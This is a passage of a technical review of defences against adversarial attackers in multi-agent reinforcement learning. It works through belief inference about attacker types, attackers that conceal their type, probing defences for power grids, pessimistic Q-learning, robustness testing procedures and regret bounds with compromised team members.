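The most surprising result came when Kazari and Dán replaced the belief network's output with the true type, meaning the victim and the severity band. The win rate against ACT fell from 0.72 to 0.34, about the same as with no belief at all. In Spread, the version with the true type also did worse against ACT and Gen-Maxmin's attacker, but it did better against DYN-1 (0.78 compared with 0.67).

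Kazari and Dán explain that the type identifies how severe an attack is but not which attack it is. A team that always receives the correct band in training can learn one response for each band, suited to that band's attacker. That response is wrong if a new attack is equally severe but behaves quite differently. A learned belief depends on what the agents have seen, so if the new attack resembles another band's attacker, the team can respond as it would to that attacker. This also explains why the defender described earlier as "told the type" won 75 per cent against ACT, since it had trained against ACT itself.

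Loss of memory may also be part of the explanation. Only the belief network is recurrent, as in the method of Li and colleagues, so replacing the belief with the true type also removes most of the team's memory of how the victim has behaved. Giving the true type to a recurrent policy would help distinguish the two explanations.

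## Inferring the attacker's type in operation, and attackers that hide it

A defender trained against a list of attacker types must still infer during operation which type it faces. Li and colleagues gave each agent a belief network to do this. These beliefs are useful only if the attacker's behaviour reveals its type, and an attacker who knows that the defender is learning may behave differently to hide it.

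### When observations separate the types

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in terms of odds. After each observation o, the defender multiplies the odds of type θ against type θ′ by the likelihood ratio

P(o | h, θ) / P(o | h, θ′),

where h is the history so far. If this ratio is always 1, the odds stay at their prior value however long the run lasts, and the defender can never tell the two types apart.

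Suppose that sensor A in the two-sensor plant gives a suspicious reading in 5 per cent of control steps when it is honest, and in 20 per cent when type A corrupts it. The prior odds of type A against type N (no attacker) are 1 to 8. Each suspicious reading multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each ordinary reading multiplies them by 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84. During an attack, the logarithm of the odds therefore rises by an average of

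0.2 × ln 4 + 0.8 × ln 0.84 ≈ 0.14

per step. At that rate the odds reach 19 to 1 after about 36 steps.

A more careful attacker might keep suspicious readings down to 10 per cent. The average rise is then about 0.02 per step, and the defender needs about 243 steps to become equally sure. By then the attacker has added about 12 suspicious readings, compared with about 5 in the stronger attack. If damage is proportional to the number of false readings, the careful attacker does more than twice as much before the defender identifies it.

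The defender's actions also affect what it can learn, though it only needs to distinguish types that call for different actions. If the controller can check only the sensor it is using, it gets no evidence about type A while relying on sensor B, and none about type B while relying on sensor A. The second gap is harmless because type B cannot hurt a controller that uses sensor A.

### An attacker who waits

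The plant now runs for two rounds, and the second counts five times as much as the first, perhaps because the reactor is making a more valuable product then. The attacker's type is the same in both rounds. There is no noise, so the defender always notices by the end of a round if the sensor it used was corrupt. The defender relies on sensor A in the first round, then picks whichever sensor has the higher expected reward given its belief.

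If type A strikes at once, the defender earns 0 in the first round but learns its opponent's type. It then switches to sensor B and earns 5 × 8 = 40 in the second round. If type A waits, the defender earns 10 in the first round and sees nothing unusual. It therefore relies on sensor A again, and type A strikes in the second round, when the stakes are higher.

| | Total against type N | Total against type A | Total against type B | Expected total |
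|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender uses its belief, type A strikes at once | 60 | 40 | 60 | 58 |
| Defender uses its belief, type A waits | 60 | 10 | 60 | 55 |
| Defender uses the 0.375 mixture in both rounds | 52.5 | 30 | 30 | 48 |

A defender who assumes that type A always strikes at once expects a payoff of 58 and takes a quiet first round as proof that type A is absent. But an attacker that wants to harm the defender will wait, because waiting leaves the defender with 10 instead of 40. A belief network trained only against attackers who strike early would also wrongly rule out type A after a quiet first round.

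A defender who doesn't make such a mistake does no better against type A. The following checks show that the second row of the table is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

- Type A has no reason to strike early, because that would leave the defender with 40 instead of 10.
- When type A waits, a quiet first round is equally likely under every type, so the belief in type A stays at 0.1. Sensor A is then worth 5 × 9.0 = 45 in the second round and sensor B only 5 × 7.4 = 37.
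- Using sensor B in the first round would earn at most 8 instead of 10, and would reveal nothing about type A.
- A corrupted sensor A in the first round has probability zero in this equilibrium, so Bayes' rule does not apply to it. Only type A could have caused it, though, so the defender can safely switch to sensor B.

The defender's beliefs are correct throughout, yet it earns 20 less against type A than the fixed mixture guarantees. A defender who trusts its prior and cares only about the average should accept this loss, since it earns 55 on average rather than 48. Better inference alone cannot protect a defender against the worst case.

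Waiting also has a price for the attacker, which gives up the harm it could have done earlier. If the second round counts w times as much as the first, striking at once leaves the defender with 8w and waiting leaves it with 10. Waiting therefore pays only if w is above 1.25. In the matching game of Li and colleagues, all 100 rounds count the same. An attacker who cooperates for k rounds before spoiling one leaves the team with

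k + (99 − k)/2 = 49.5 + k/2

points, so each round of pretence costs the attacker half a point. Good results in such a game are weak evidence about attackers who have something to gain by hiding.

### Beliefs that settle in the wrong place

Li and colleagues' argument for acting on beliefs relies on those beliefs converging to the attacker's true type, which the attacker can prevent by hiding it. In the plant, the quiet period could last a thousand rounds instead of one, and the belief in type A would still be 0.1. The argument also concerns the worst-case attacker, which is the most likely to hide if hiding benefits it.

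In some games an attacker can profit from hiding its type forever, even if all rounds count equally. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the theory in the 1960s for two players with opposed interests who play the same game repeatedly, with only one of them knowing which game it is.

For example, suppose a plant has two valves. A type 1 attacker can do damage only through valve 1, and a type 2 attacker only through valve 2. The two types are equally likely. Every night the attacker tampers with one valve and the defender guards one. The defender loses 1 if the attacker tampers with the valve that matters to its type while the defender guards the other. Each morning the defender learns which valve the attacker chose, but not whether it did damage.

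An attacker who always goes for its own valve causes an expected loss of 1/2 on the first night. After that, the defender knows its type and guards the right valve every night. An attacker who chooses a valve by tossing a coin wastes half its attempts on the other valve, but causes an expected loss of 1/4 every night. Both types choose this way, so the defender's belief about the attacker's type stays at 1/2. Over 100 nights, the total expected loss is 25 from the attacker who tosses a coin and 0.5 from the one who always goes for its own valve.

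For a general belief b in type 1, let u(b) be the loss per night when the attacker has to ignore its own type. If the attacker chooses valve 1 with probability x, the defender loses bx on average by guarding valve 2 and (1 − b)(1 − x) by guarding valve 1. The attacker does best by making these two losses equal, which gives x = 1 − b and u(b) = b(1 − b).

Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run average loss is cav u(b), where cav u is the smallest concave function that is never below u. Here u is concave, so the attacker should reveal nothing. Where cav u is above u, the attacker gains by revealing something, and may do best by revealing only part of what it knows. It does this by randomising with probabilities that depend on its type, which moves the defender's belief to one of several values that average to b.

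Learning still helps the defender in the valve game. If the defender could not learn, the attacker would go for its own valve every night and cause a loss of 1/2. Because it risks discovery, the attacker instead has to waste half its attempts.

If the defender's model of each type is right, its expected next belief always equals its present one. Starting from a prior b, the squared changes in belief therefore add up to at most b(1 − b) on average. With a prior of 1/2, the belief can move by 0.1 or more on at most 25 nights on average, because 25 × 0.1² = 0.25. The belief always settles, but it can settle far from the truth if the attacker hides its type. The theorem covers a game that repeats unchanged. When actions also change the state, as in most control tasks, the incentive to hide depends on the state as well as on the belief.

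An attacker can also imitate a different type to mislead a defender who is still choosing a policy. In the guard game, attacker X does the most damage at target 1 and attacker Y prefers target 2. A guard who knew he faced only X would cover target 1 with probability 5/7 and lose 2.86 a night. If he knew he faced only Y, he would cover it with probability just above 1/3 and lose about 2. Suppose the guard watches the attacks for a trial period and then fixes his strategy. If X behaves like Y during the trial, the guard will choose to cover target 1 with probability just above 1/3. X can then switch to target 1 and cost him about 6.67 a night, compared with 3.75 for a guard who used the maximin strategy without learning. The algorithm of Bollini and colleagues assumes that every attacker plays its best response in every round, which rules out this kind of deception.

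### Probing for a hidden attacker

A defender can act in ways that make different attackers behave differently. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to companies that coordinate many small generators, batteries and similar devices on a local electricity grid. These companies usually don't know the grid's layout, so they can't calculate what their voltage readings should be.

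1. Some devices change their power output by small amounts, following a secret pseudo-random sequence.
2. Other devices measure the voltage. For small changes this should move by about x_p ΔP + x_q ΔQ, where ΔP and ΔQ are the changes in active and reactive power. The company estimates the coefficients x_p and x_q from readings taken when there is no attack.
3. A detector compares the measured voltages with the expected pattern. If the pattern is missing or distorted, it reports an attack.
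4. The company updates its belief about the attacker from the detector's output.
5. A Stackelberg calculation finds the best perturbation for that belief, and an RL policy chooses the one to apply. The policy pays a penalty for departing from the Stackelberg solution.

An intruder who replaces the voltage readings with invented ones does not know the secret sequence, so the invented readings lack the pattern.

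Larger perturbations make detection more reliable but disturb the grid more. With the detector's error setting at 5 per cent, the paper's formula gives a 64 per cent chance of recognising normal operation when the pattern is four times as strong as the noise, and 99 per cent when it is eight times as strong. The formula printed for the probability of catching an attack mistakenly gives the probability of missing one. Using it in the Stackelberg calculation would favour weak perturbations, but the better of the two game-guided policies chose stronger ones than its unguided counterpart. This suggests that the mistake is only in the text.

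The belief covers the kind of attack, when it starts, how quickly it builds up, and the attacker's aggressiveness a and stealth s. The strength of every simulated attack is proportional to a(1 − s). An attacker with a = 0.5 and s = 0 therefore produces the same signals as one with a = 1 and s = 0.5, and no amount of data can distinguish them. This is harmless because the same defence suits both.

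Algikar and colleagues prove that each Stackelberg calculation has a solution if the sets of possible actions are closed and bounded and the payoffs are continuous. They also bound the expected gap between the reward of the best response to the attacker's true profile and the reward of the action taken:

L_θ √tr(Σ) + L²/λ.

Here Σ is the covariance of the belief, λ is the weight of the penalty for departing from the Stackelberg solution, and L_θ and L limit how fast the payoffs can change. The second term arises because departing from the Stackelberg solution by a distance d incurs a penalty of λd² and can gain at most Ld elsewhere, so d is at most L/λ. A departure of that size can reduce the defender's reward by at most L²/λ.

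The first term shrinks as the belief becomes more concentrated, but the expectation assumes that the true attacker is drawn at random from that belief. If the defender has become confident of the wrong profile, the bound is small but gives the defender no protection.

The experiments used two standard test grids, with 7 and 62 controllable devices. During a run, the attacker switched between falsifying voltage readings, altering power commands and blocking messages, and the defender had to identify the current attack. Some tests let the attacker's profile drift over time, some changed the grid's wiring after training, and some did both. The scores are macro-F1, an average over the three kinds of attack that penalises both misses and wrong identifications and has a maximum of 1.

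| Method | Small grid, drift | Small grid, rewired | Small grid, both | Large grid, drift | Large grid, rewired | Large grid, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 with game guidance | 0.650 | 0.699 | 0.714 | 0.696 | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| TD3 alone | 0.571 | 0.608 | 0.620 | 0.513 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| PPO with game guidance | 0.572 | 0.591 | 0.591 | 0.649 | 0.586 | 0.587 |
| PPO alone | 0.625 | 0.652 | 0.670 | 0.664 | 0.630 | 0.632 |
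| Random perturbations | 0.606 | 0.670 | 0.660 | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.517 |

Guidance from the game improved one RL algorithm, TD3, in all six tests and made the other, PPO, worse in all six. Algikar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their approach "consistently outperforms" RL alone. On the small grid, random perturbations without any learning came within about 0.05 of the best method, a gap well within the variation between the ten runs. The strongest evidence for the game is TD3's gain of nearly 0.2 on the large grid. The guided policy's perturbations made the pattern only 0.14 decibels clearer there, or about 3 per cent, so a clearer signal is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

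The drifting attacker was not trying to distort the belief about its type. Algikar and colleagues leave attackers who try to cancel the pattern to future work, along with those who coordinate attacks on several devices. This kind of probing also does not reveal an intruder who has access but is not yet interfering, because the pattern would remain intact.

It can still make waiting less attractive. Suppose the second round in the plant consists of five ordinary rounds, and the defender notices a strike after the first of them. A type A attacker who waits then leaves the defender with 10 + 0 + 4 × 8 = 42. This is more than the 40 the defender gets if the attacker strikes at once, so the attacker no longer gains by waiting. The loss in the two-round game comes from the harm an attacker can do before the defender reacts, and faster detection reduces that harm.

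Hu, Ralston and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Inference in Stackelberg Games*, study how a player can probe an opponent to learn its intentions. A leader moves along a path x(t), and a follower then tries to stay close to M · x(t), where M is a number the leader doesn't know. The leader has its own route to follow but may depart from it to learn more about M.

If the leader stays at zero, followers behave the same whatever their M, so the leader learns nothing. The further it moves from zero, the more their responses differ. Its maximum-likelihood estimate of M is correct on average, and doubling the size of the path cuts the estimate's variance to a quarter. Information from repeated episodes adds up, so the leader can stop probing once the variance is low enough. The best path does not depend on the true M, so the leader can plan its probing before it has learned anything.

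The follower in this model randomises its actions to conceal its intent, but this doesn't work because in continuous time the random choices average out and leave the variance of the leader's estimate unchanged. Hu and colleagues assume that the follower doesn't know the leader is trying to learn M, so it always does what is best for its true M. A follower that knew this could act for a while as if M were different, like X imitating Y. The leader also has to know how the follower moves and the rest of its objective.

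### Adapting without a prior

An agent can also choose whichever policy has been earning the most reward, without inferring who is attacking. PROTECTED, from Liu and colleagues' *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, chooses this way among a few trained policies when an attacker may be falsifying observations.

A more ambitious goal is for the defender's average regret, compared with the best of all possible policies, to vanish over many episodes. Liu and colleagues first prove that no algorithm can guarantee this against every sequence of attackers at a rate that depends only polynomially on the numbers of states, actions and steps. The result holds even if the attacker can replace each state with only one particular false state. Their proof uses false states in which actions have very different effects from those in the true one, so the result may not apply to small disturbances in a smoothly behaving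 system.

The defender therefore compares itself with a finite set of policies. Its average regret against all policies is then at most the bandit bound for the set plus a gap. The gap is the largest advantage, against any attacker, that a policy outside the set has over the best policy inside it. The bandit bound shrinks with more episodes, but the gap does not, because it depends on which policies are in the set.

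Training builds up the set one policy at a time. Each new policy trains together with an attacker, and both are optimized to make the new policy's advantage over the best existing one as large as possible. The attacker therefore looks for an attack that the existing policies handle worse than a new policy could, rather than for the most damaging attack. In theory the process reaches any desired gap above zero after finitely many policies, but in bad cases that number is enormous. Liu and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and H steps in which any set of fewer than 2ᴴ policies has a gap of at least 1/4, so getting below that gap in a 20-step task takes over a million policies.

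Five were enough in their experiments, which compared PROTECTED with three methods that prepare for the worst case, using four walking and running robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The table gives the average reward per episode for PROTECTED and for WocaR-PPO, which earlier work had found to be the most robust in most of these tasks. PA-AD is the strongest of the attacks.

| Robot | PROTECTED, no attack | WocaR-PPO, no attack | PROTECTED, PA-AD | WocaR-PPO, PA-AD |
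|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,652 | 3,616 | 2,896 | 2,579 |
| Walker2d | 6,319 | 4,156 | 5,803 | 2,722 |
| Halfcheetah | 7,095 | 6,032 | 4,411 | 4,269 |
| Ant | 5,769 | 5,596 | 4,312 | 3,164 |

PROTECTED had the highest average reward in 19 of 20 comparisons, which included three weaker attacks. Some margins were small compared with the variation between episodes, though not those for Walker2d. Three policies were enough to beat the other methods under PA-AD. Training took about twice as long as for two of those methods. On the Ant robot, PROTECTED also earned more than they did against an attacker who switched PA-AD on and off.

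An attacker can still exploit this method's memory, even though the method has no belief to manipulate. PROTECTED needed up to 800 episodes to find the best policy against an unfamiliar attacker who did not change. Suppose a plant has 1,000 runs, and a type A attacker stays quiet for the first 800 and strikes in the last 200. Always relying on sensor A earns 10 per run before the attack and nothing during it, for a total of 8,000. Always relying on sensor B earns 8 per run, which also totals 8,000. Switching from A to B when the attack starts would earn 9,600. The regret guarantee compares the defender only with the best single policy, so a total just under 8,000 satisfies it.

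The guarantee also counts all episodes equally, so an attacker who attacks only in the most important episode barely changes the average regret. With two policies and two episodes, the bound is 1.67 times the highest possible reward, so it rules out nothing.

### Preparing for everything still possible

The defender can also keep a record of what it has ruled out and prepare for the worst of what remains. Xiaolin Sun and Zizhan Zheng proposed a method of this kind in 2024 for attackers who falsify observations within a known budget. The defender maintains a set of states that it could be in. After each observation it removes the states that the attacker could not have disguised as the reported one. After each action it replaces the remaining states with those they could have led to. It then takes the action a that maximises

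min over m in the set of Q(m, a),

where Q(m, a) is the learned value of action a in state m.

The defender removes a state from the set only when it has become impossible, so an attacker cannot lull the defender by behaving well. This protection can fail if the attacker exceeds the budget, because the defender may then discard the true state.

The original method also assumes the worst case when it learns Q. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (November 2026) separates pessimism in learning from pessimism in acting. It trains one version with worst-case targets and another with ordinary targets, then tests each with the worst-case rule and with a greedy rule that treats the reported state as true.

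The main test is a 5 × 5 grid on which the agent's reward is −1 for each step, +10 for reaching a gold cell and −10 for reaching a bomb. The attacker can report the agent's position as a neighbouring cell. Episodes end after 1,000 steps if the agent has reached neither the gold nor the bomb. The figures are averages over 500 training runs. The last column uses each run's worst result from 22 cases, 21 with a trained attacker and one with no attack.

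| How it learned Q | How it acts | No attacker | Attackers trained for its rule | Worst of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | Greedy | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Worst-case targets | Worst case | −687 | −435 | −744 |
| Worst-case targets | Greedy | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Ordinary targets, data from attacked runs | Greedy | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| Ordinary targets, data from attacked runs | Worst case | −732 | −611 | −848 |

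Most of the protection comes from choosing actions by the worst-case rule. In the last column, switching from the greedy rule to the worst-case rule helped in 90 per cent of runs with worst-case targets and in 76 per cent of runs with ordinary targets. Training on attacked runs without the worst-case rule was little better than ordinary Q-learning.

This caution severely hurts the agent's performance on the small grid. With no attacker, the fully pessimistic agent scored −687, and about 70 per cent of its episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit. The set of possible states usually contained three or four cells, and one of them was often next to the bomb because the map was so small. The agent avoided the bomb and never reached the gold. In 268 of the 500 runs, its worst result came when nobody was attacking, so an intruder could do more damage to this agent by making its operators fear an attack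 than by carrying one out.

Knowing what the defender suspects also helps an attacker. The fully pessimistic agent scored −159 against attackers who saw only the true state, and −435 against attackers who could also see the agent's set of possible states.

The rule did much better in the study's other two tasks. On a continuous version of the same grid, where the attacker could shift each reported coordinate by at most a quarter of a cell's width, the pessimistic agent scored 3.7 without an attacker and ordinary Q-learning scored 4.1. When attackers were trained against each agent, ordinary Q-learning fell to −18 and the pessimistic agent to 1.3. Earlier observations were essential, because an agent that considered every state near the latest observation, without using the earlier ones to narrow them down, scored −28.

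The third task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a maximum score of 500. The rule did not lower the score when there was no attacker. With the rule, a network that had never trained under attack still scored 500 under an attack that cut the greedy rule's score to 300. However, in a smaller test that disturbed the pole's sensors, the worst score fell from 500 to about 140 when the attacker's budget rose from 0.05 to 0.10.

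Pessimism seems to help when the attacker's budget is small compared with the differences that matter, and when the history narrows the set quickly. The study suggests using the worst-case rule only when the set is large or the best two actions are nearly equal, but does not test this. Computing time is a smaller concern, since each decision took 2 to 34 times as long as with the greedy rule but never much more than a millisecond.

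The same idea works for types in the two-round plant. The defender relies on sensor A in the first round. If it finds the sensor corrupted, the attacker must be type A, so the defender switches to sensor B. Otherwise it has ruled nothing out, so it uses the 0.375 mixture in the second round. The defender gets 40 against a type A attacker who strikes in the first round, 10 + 5 × 5 = 35 against one who waits, and 35 against type B. No policy can guarantee more than 35, because an attacker who is equally likely to be of either type and waits for the second round limits every policy to 10 + 25 = 35.

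This policy has an expected total of 50, so it beats the fixed mixture both on average and in the worst case. If the defender accepts a guaranteed minimum of 30, it can rely on sensor A half the time after a quiet first round. That raises its expected total to 51, compared with 48 for the fixed mixture with the same guarantee.

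## Testing the trained policy and stating what is guaranteed

The defender can calculate the worst-case value of any policy in the two-sensor plant with a few lines of arithmetic. This isn't possible for a neural network that steers a team of robots, so the defender has to attack the network and measure how it performs.

### Why a test gives only an upper bound

The reward of a policy π under every attack in the stated set is at least its worst-case value, W(π). The lowest reward in a series of tests is therefore an upper bound on W(π), while a guarantee needs a lower bound.

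The gap can be large. A controller that always relies on sensor A has a worst-case value of 0, but a tester who tries only attacks on sensor B will measure 10. A trained attacker can also miss the best attack. Suppose an attack has no effect until the attacker has made a particular series of 20 yes-or-no choices. A learner that starts by choosing at random will complete the series about once in a million episodes, and until then its reward will not depend on how much of the series it gets right.

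If the tester knew that its attacker came within ε of the most harmful one, the measured reward minus ε would be a lower bound on the policy's reward against any attacker. In small models the tester can compute the best attack, so ε is zero. When the attacker is a neural network, ε is unknown.

### The test procedure

1. Freeze the weights of the policy and of any belief network, but let their memory keep running.
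2. For each attacker type, train a new attacker from scratch against the frozen policy. Repeat this with several random seeds and more than one training method.
3. Add attacks from outside the list of types, such as extra victims, larger budgets, false readings, random faults, attackers that behave well at first, and attackers trained against other defences.
4. Pick out the most harmful attack, then measure its effect again on new episodes.
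5. Repeat the whole test on policies trained from other seeds.
6. Report the reward without an attack, the lowest reward under attack, the average under the prior, and the result for each type.

A defender who retrains the policy after a bad test result has to test it again with new attackers, because the old ones have become training data.

The attacker needs to be trained with several seeds because a single run may fail to find the most harmful attack. If each run has a 30 per cent chance of finding it, five runs have an 83 per cent chance of finding it at least once. Attackers trained against other defences also provide a useful check. If one of them does more harm than the new attacker with the same powers, the new attacker has not finished learning, since it could have behaved the same way.

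The attacker also needs memory, because a defender with a belief network reacts to what has happened so far, and an attacker that cannot remember the past will struggle to exploit this. In Li and colleagues' published settings, the belief network is recurrent but the test attacker's network is not. Such an attacker may never learn to cooperate for a while and then attack, unless its current observation shows how far the episode has gone.

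The attacker should try to lower the same quantity that the tester reports. In StarCraft, attackers usually learn to reduce the team's reward, while Kazari and Dán report the share of battles won. The attack that lowers the reward most may not be the one that lowers the win rate most.

Defences can rank differently by average result than by worst result. When Kazari and Dán tested defences in a battle with eleven marines, their method had the highest average win rate over seven attacks, 0.61 against 0.59 for RAP, but its lowest win rate was 0.29, compared with 0.40 for RAP.

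### How many episodes a test needs

Hoeffding's inequality limits the error from testing on a finite number of episodes. If n independent episodes each score between 0 and 1, the probability that their average differs from the true mean by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting this to 0.05 gives

t = √(ln 40 / 2n).

Kazari and Dán measured each win rate for a team of five over n = 250 battles, which makes t about 0.09. A measured win rate of 0.60 therefore puts the true rate between about 0.51 and 0.69. The usual normal approximation gives a narrower margin of about 0.06, but Hoeffding's inequality holds exactly for any sample size and any true rate. Reducing the Hoeffding margin to 0.02 takes about 4,600 episodes.

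The margin is wider for a single victim because only 50 of the 250 battles are against each of the five victims, which makes t 0.19. Ten attacks and five victims make 50 combinations, and a tester has to allow a margin of 0.28 for each to be 95 per cent confident that all 50 lie within their margins at once.

Picking the lowest of many measured win rates also biases the estimate downward. Suppose ten attacks all leave the team with a true win rate of 0.60. With 250 battles each, the lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 0.55 on average, because the tester has selected the unluckiest sample. The procedure therefore measures the chosen attack again on new episodes.

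None of these margins covers differences between training runs. Suppose a defender trains five teams from different seeds and their win rates have a standard deviation of 0.10. The 95 per cent interval for the method's average win rate is about ±0.12, however many battles each team plays. Attacking every member of these teams produces more results, but they still come from only five training runs, so an analysis that treats them all as independent can make the interval too narrow.

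### Which attacks were new in the two team studies

Li and colleagues followed much of this procedure, including training new attackers against the frozen networks. These attackers could use the full state of the game while learning, but only their victim's observations in the test. While training the team, Li and colleagues had kept the version that did best against its training attacker without losing reward when nobody attacked. Because they selected that version by its results against the training attacker, only a new attacker can give a fair test.

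The reported average gains are weaker evidence. Only one of the 11 attacks in each average came from an attacker trained against the defence under test, so the most demanding test counts for only one eleventh of the average. The team's near-maximum reward is more informative because it comes from the new attackers alone. Even so, each combination of team and victim had only one attacker, so the test does not show how much the result depended on that attacker's luck.

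Kazari and Dán's win rates show how the BATPAL team performs against ten varied attackers, but the team's worst-case value could be well below the lowest of these rates, because they do not identify any of the attackers as newly trained against the finished team. The four severity attackers learned alongside the team, which could adapt to them, and three others came from rival methods. The remaining three, ACT, DYN-1 and DYN-2, learned against teammates with fixed policies, but Kazari and Dán do not say whose policies these were.

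Both studies also had to adapt some of the rival defences. Li and colleagues converted M3DDPG from continuous to discrete actions, and Kazari and Dán extended RAP from one agent to a team and Gen-Maxmin from two agents to more than two. A poor result for an adapted method is only limited evidence against the original.

### Defences that failed against new attackers

The robot runner of Gleave and colleagues withstood the attacker it had trained against but then lost to a new one. Superhuman Go programs have shown a similar weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to protect these programs by training them on hand-made positions, training them in repeated rounds against new attackers, and changing the network's architecture. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the attacks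 that worked reliably were new versions of the same basic trick, which exploits groups of stones arranged in a ring. These results don't show how well later programs would do.

An appendix by Kazari and Dán shows what can happen when the attacker has more power than any type on the defender's list. ROMANCE is a defence for teams whose attacker can tamper with only a limited number of actions. In the 2s3z battle, it won 97 per cent of the time without an attack, but between 5 and 23 per cent against seven attackers without such a limit. Kazari and Dán call the comparison unfair to ROMANCE. It is unfair as a contest between methods, but it is the right test for a defender who isn't sure that the limit holds.

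### Teammates who overwrite the plan

Such tests take place before deployment. A defender might also hope to run the system under attack and improve it from experience until the results are good. Sun and Wang examine how far this can work for a team with compromised members.

In this model, a central controller announces a planned action for every agent. An unknown group of agents is compromised and stays the same throughout, and there is no prior over the possible groups. The attacker sees the plan and can replace only the compromised agents' actions. The controller then sees the reward and the next state, but never learns which agents are compromised or which actions the agents carried out.

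The controller can treat the attacker as uncertainty about how the environment responds to its actions. When the controller plans action a in state s, each action u that the attacker could substitute gives one probability distribution over the reward and the next state. By randomising, the attacker can produce any mixture of these distributions. The result is a robust MDP, in which an opponent picks the outcome probabilities from a known type of set at every step. Sun and Wang prove that every attacking strategy corresponds to a way of picking from these sets, and vice versa.

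For an episode of H steps, the best worst-case value then follows by working backwards from V_{H+1}(s) = 0:

V_h(s) = max over a of [ min over u of E( r + V_{h+1}(s′) ) ],

where the expectation is for the actions left after replacement u. The minimum comes after the maximum because the attacker sees a before it chooses u.

Because of this order, the controller does not need to randomise. Each planned action has a worst outcome, and a random choice among actions earns a weighted average of those outcomes, which cannot exceed the best of them. Always relying on sensor B, with its guarantee of 2, was therefore best against an attacker who sees the choice of sensor.

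An attacker who cannot see the plan must pick one replacement, or one mixture of replacements, for all the actions the controller might have chosen. The attacker then minimises the average over those actions, and randomising can help the controller, as it did against the blind attacker. Li and colleagues let the team and the attacker act simultaneously, so their finding that robust teams may have to randomise does not conflict with this result. The result also requires that the attacker has no budget limiting its attacks over the whole episode, because such a budget would link its choices at different steps.

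A similar recursion gives the worst-case value of a given policy:

V_h(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · [ min over u of E( r + V_{h+1}(s′) ) ].

A defender with an accurate model can run it for every group of agents that might be compromised and take the lowest result. This gives a lower bound, which testing with individual attackers cannot provide, but it is practical only for small problems. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions in every state, and if the policy has memory, the state must also include the memory's contents.

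### Good results that hide a weak policy

Sun and Wang measure learning over K episodes in two ways. Let v* be the best worst-case value any policy can have, W(π_k) the worst-case value of the policy used in episode k, and m_k its expected reward against the attack that actually took place. The security regret is the sum of v* − W(π_k) over all episodes. The return regret is the sum of v* − m_k. Since

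v* − W(π_k) = (v* − m_k) + (m_k − W(π_k)),

the security regret equals the return regret plus the sum of m_k − W(π_k), which they call the response gap. The gap is never negative, and it is large when the attacker does much less harm than it could.

Suppose the plant's defender always relies on sensor A, and an attacker who can see this does nothing for now. Then v* is 2, W is 0 and m is 10. The return regret per run looks excellent at −8, but the response gap is 10 and the security regret is 2. The defender can estimate m from its records but not W, because W depends on attacks that did not happen.

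Sun and Wang prove that no learning method can avoid this problem. Their proof uses two one-step games that can be pictured as a plant with three pumps. A compromised agent controls the main pump, and an honest agent switches on one of two backup pumps. Only one backup works, and the defender does not know which. The reward is 1 if the main pump runs or the chosen backup works, and 0 otherwise.

- In either plant, a policy that always chooses the working backup is certain to earn 1, so v* is 1.
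- The attacker keeps the main pump running in every episode. The reward is always 1, whichever backup the honest agent chooses, and the return regret is 0.
- The records are identical in the two plants, so the defender chooses backup 1 with the same probability p in both.
- If backup 1 is the one that works, the policy's worst-case value is p and its security regret is 1 − p. If backup 2 is the one that works, the worst-case value is 1 − p and the security regret is p.

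The two security regrets add up to 1 in every episode and to K over K episodes, so the expected security regret is at least K/2 in at least one of the plants. After 1,000 episodes with a perfect record, the defender knows no more about the backups than it did at the start. Knowing which agent is compromised would not help, since the proof already assumes the defender knows this.

Surviving the attacks seen so far does not guarantee that a policy is safe against new ones, because its record would look the same if an attacker were waiting for a better moment.

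The proof assumes that the defender sees only the results of the attacker's own choices, so it does not rule out learning about security in other ways. For example, a defender who can stop the main pump in a simulator will find out in one trial which backup works, if the simulator has the same working backup as the real plant. Training new attackers against a frozen policy serves the same purpose in larger systems.

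### What learning under attack can guarantee

Sun and Wang also give a learning method with a positive guarantee. Let S be the number of states, A the number of joint actions and D the total response gap over K episodes, and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. The expected security regret is at most

114 · H² · S · √(A · K · Λ) + E[D], where Λ = log(128 · H² · A · (K + 1)² · K⁴).

The first term grows roughly as √K, so its average per episode shrinks towards zero. The second term is zero if every attack is the most harmful one possible, and at most εK if every attack comes within ε of that. If the attacker chooses less harmful attacks, this term can grow in proportion to K, as it does with the pumps.

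In each episode, the method predicts the results of every policy and excludes the models of the plant that fit earlier results too poorly. It then assigns each policy a probability to limit the possible loss under the remaining models, and draws one policy to use. It has no step for identifying the compromised agents. Sun and Wang adapted the method from work by Appel and Kosoy, whose approach would give a bound proportional to S^1.5. They reduced the bound's dependence to S by checking the predictions once per step of the episode instead of separately for every state.

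Sun and Wang's guarantee assumes an oracle, a subroutine that they do not supply. In every episode, the oracle must assign probabilities to the policies, and its choice must come within 1/K² of the best possible one. Sun and Wang do not show that a computer can do this in polynomial time.

The constants are also large. No policy can lose more than H per episode, so the bound is informative only when it is below HK. For a one-step game with one state and two agents with two actions each, the first term falls below HK only after about five million episodes. With ten steps, 100 states and 16 joint actions, this takes about 40 trillion episodes. The theorem shows how regret depends on the size of the problem, but an operator could not use it as a safety certificate.

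The same expression without the response gap bounds the return regret, whatever the attacker does. A weakness that nobody exploits doesn't reduce the reward earned during learning, so this bound is enough for a defender who cares only about that reward, but not for one who plans to freeze the policy afterwards. If the latter deploys one of the K policies at random, its expected shortfall in worst-case value is the security regret divided by K, which includes the average response gap.

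### What each kind of theorem covers

The theorems behind the Bayesian and robust methods guarantee different things, and a neural controller meets few of their assumptions in full.

| Theorem | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What changes with a neural controller |
|---|---|---|---|
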